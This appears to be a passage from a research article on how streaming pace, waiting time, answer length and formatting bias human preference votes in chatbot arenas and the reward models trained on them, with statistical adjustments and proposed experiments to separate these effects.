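Suppose that answers stream at 600 words a minute, and that annotators lower an answer's log-odds of being preferred by 0.1 for every ten seconds it takes to finish. A 300-word answer finishes 20 seconds after a 100-word one, so it loses 0.2 log-odds and wins only 45% of comparisons when the two are equally good. A reward model can match these choices by subtracting 0.1 from an answer's score for every 100 words. A chatbot trained with that reward model would learn to write shorter answers, even for users who receive the whole text at once.

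If annotators instead enjoyed watching text appear, they would rate longer answers higher because those take longer to display, and the reward model would learn to favour length. Similarly, if one model streams slowly and uses many headings, the reward model could attribute the effect of its speed to the headings.

The extra time that long answers take to stream probably doesn't explain most of the preference for them in the French arena. Chen and colleagues found that an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often. If streaming time caused this, answers that streamed unusually slowly for their length should also have won more often, but they showed no detectable benefit.

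This confusion should not arise in annotation projects that show stored answers in full. Length can still affect the labels when annotators hurry, because a long answer gives them more text to skip.

### Giving both answers the same display

*Copilot Arena* is a code editor extension that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other. Chi and colleagues display neither until both are finished, so that users can't favour the one that arrives first. Programmers vote by accepting a suggestion, which takes them a median of seven seconds.

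Holding back the faster suggestion makes everyone wait for the slower one. Programmers became less likely to accept either suggestion as the wait grew. Chi and colleagues reduced the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by selecting faster pairs of models more often. Showing both suggestions at once makes each comparison fairer, but the people who vote after a long wait may be unusually patient or need help more.

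If an arena can't show every answer the same way, it can choose the delivery at random, so that each model gets each kind of delivery equally often. *Copilot Arena* already randomises the position of suggestions. Programmers chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, an advantage of about 1.8 log-odds, but no model gained from this because each appeared on top about equally often.

Randomising a bias stops it from favouring particular models but still hides some of the difference in quality. If whichever suggestion is on top has an advantage of 1.8, a model with a quality lead of 0.5 wins about 56% of comparisons instead of 62%. An arena that randomised a strong delivery effect instead of removing it would also hide some of the difference.

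### Recording time and adjusting for it

Recording timings takes little effort. *PERSONAJUDGE*'s software logged how people used the interface while they made their judgments, which added no annotation time. Useful records would include when the first and last words of each answer appeared, when the rater voted, and whether the answer was a replay. The rater's browser is the best place to measure these times, because a server log misses delays between the server and the screen.

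With these records, a statistician can add a timing term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds(A beats B) = (q_A − q_B) + γ(t_A − t_B)

Here t is the time an answer took and γ is the estimated effect of that time on the vote. The q values then rank the models as if their answers had taken equally long. Chen and colleagues recommend that arenas either display every answer the same way or record and adjust for caching, streaming pace and the display of reasoning.

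*Copilot Arena* offers a rare example of such an adjustment. Chi and colleagues accounted for differences in waiting time and length between the two suggestions. The estimates were −0.17 log-odds for waiting time (interval −0.33 to 0.00) and +0.21 for length (interval 0.11 to 0.32). Some models in the middle of the leaderboard changed places, but the broad tiers stayed the same.

This negative estimate is weak evidence that people punish slowness. The two suggestions appeared together, so programmers couldn't see which had taken longer. The estimate may be due to chance, or suggestions that took longer may have differed in content. If they did, adjusting for time could remove a real difference in quality.

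Adjusting for formatting and length raises the same problem. Zilinskas and colleagues did this with votes from the French arena, and 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places when the adjustment also included measures of language. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

Large changes don't show that the adjusted ranking is better. For 38 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on other tests, the arena's raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. Better models may also format their answers more clearly, so an adjustment can remove part of what makes them better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

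They did not include a timing term, which would be hard to estimate from ordinary votes because time, length and formatting tend to vary together. For example, the estimated effect of one standard deviation more bold text fell from 27% higher odds of winning when considered alone to 19% alongside other formatting and 11% once length and language were included. Randomly assigning streaming rates would separate timing from the other features and give a clearer estimate of γ.

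### Experiments to separate effort from ease of reading

Chen and colleagues propose showing readers the same answer over the same length of time, either at a readable pace or mostly in a burst at the end. They would tell half the readers that software sets the pace and that it doesn't reflect how much work the model did.

If the message reduces the advantage of the gradually displayed answer without making it less comfortable to read, apparent effort is the more likely cause of that advantage. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking people how likely a specific claim is to be correct before asking for their overall judgment. This would show whether the way an answer is displayed changes what people believe or only the reasons they give for a choice.

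The message could also lead people to discount reading ease, so a smaller advantage wouldn't prove that effort was the cause. A stronger experiment would vary effort and reading ease separately and keep the total time before readers can judge the answer the same.

| | Text unfolds at a readable pace | Whole text appears at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Readers see work being done on this answer | Apparent effort and easier reading | Apparent effort only |
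| Readers know that it is a stored answer | Easier reading only | Neither |

The signs of work could be a list of the sources the model is checking. If effort matters, answers in the top row should get higher ratings than those in the bottom row, and if ease of reading matters, answers in the left column should get higher ratings than those in the right.

The same approach could show whether expertise protects raters. Lawyers and doctors could each judge both legal and medical answers, so that everyone is an expert on some answers and a novice on others. Some answers would contain known mistakes. The experimenter would first measure how fast each person reads in each field, then show answers slightly below that speed, slightly above it, or all at once.

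If pace affects experts less than novices only because experts read faster, matching the pace to each person's reading speed should remove the difference. If the reason is that experts have firmer criteria, pace should still affect them less in their own field.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose a favourable pace raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 58% among novices but only to 54% among experts. About 300 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the effect on novices. Detecting the difference between the two groups would take about 2,400 comparisons per group, and more if the same rater's choices tend to be similar.

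Researchers could randomly assign paid annotators to work with or without a timer, and to see answers streamed or all at once. Paying everyone by the hour would remove the incentive to finish early. Researchers could place known mistakes near the beginning or end of answers and count how often annotators notice them. They could then train a separate reward model on each group's choices and use every model to score the same new answers. Differences in the scores for long answers would show whether delivery or time pressure had changed how the models treat length.
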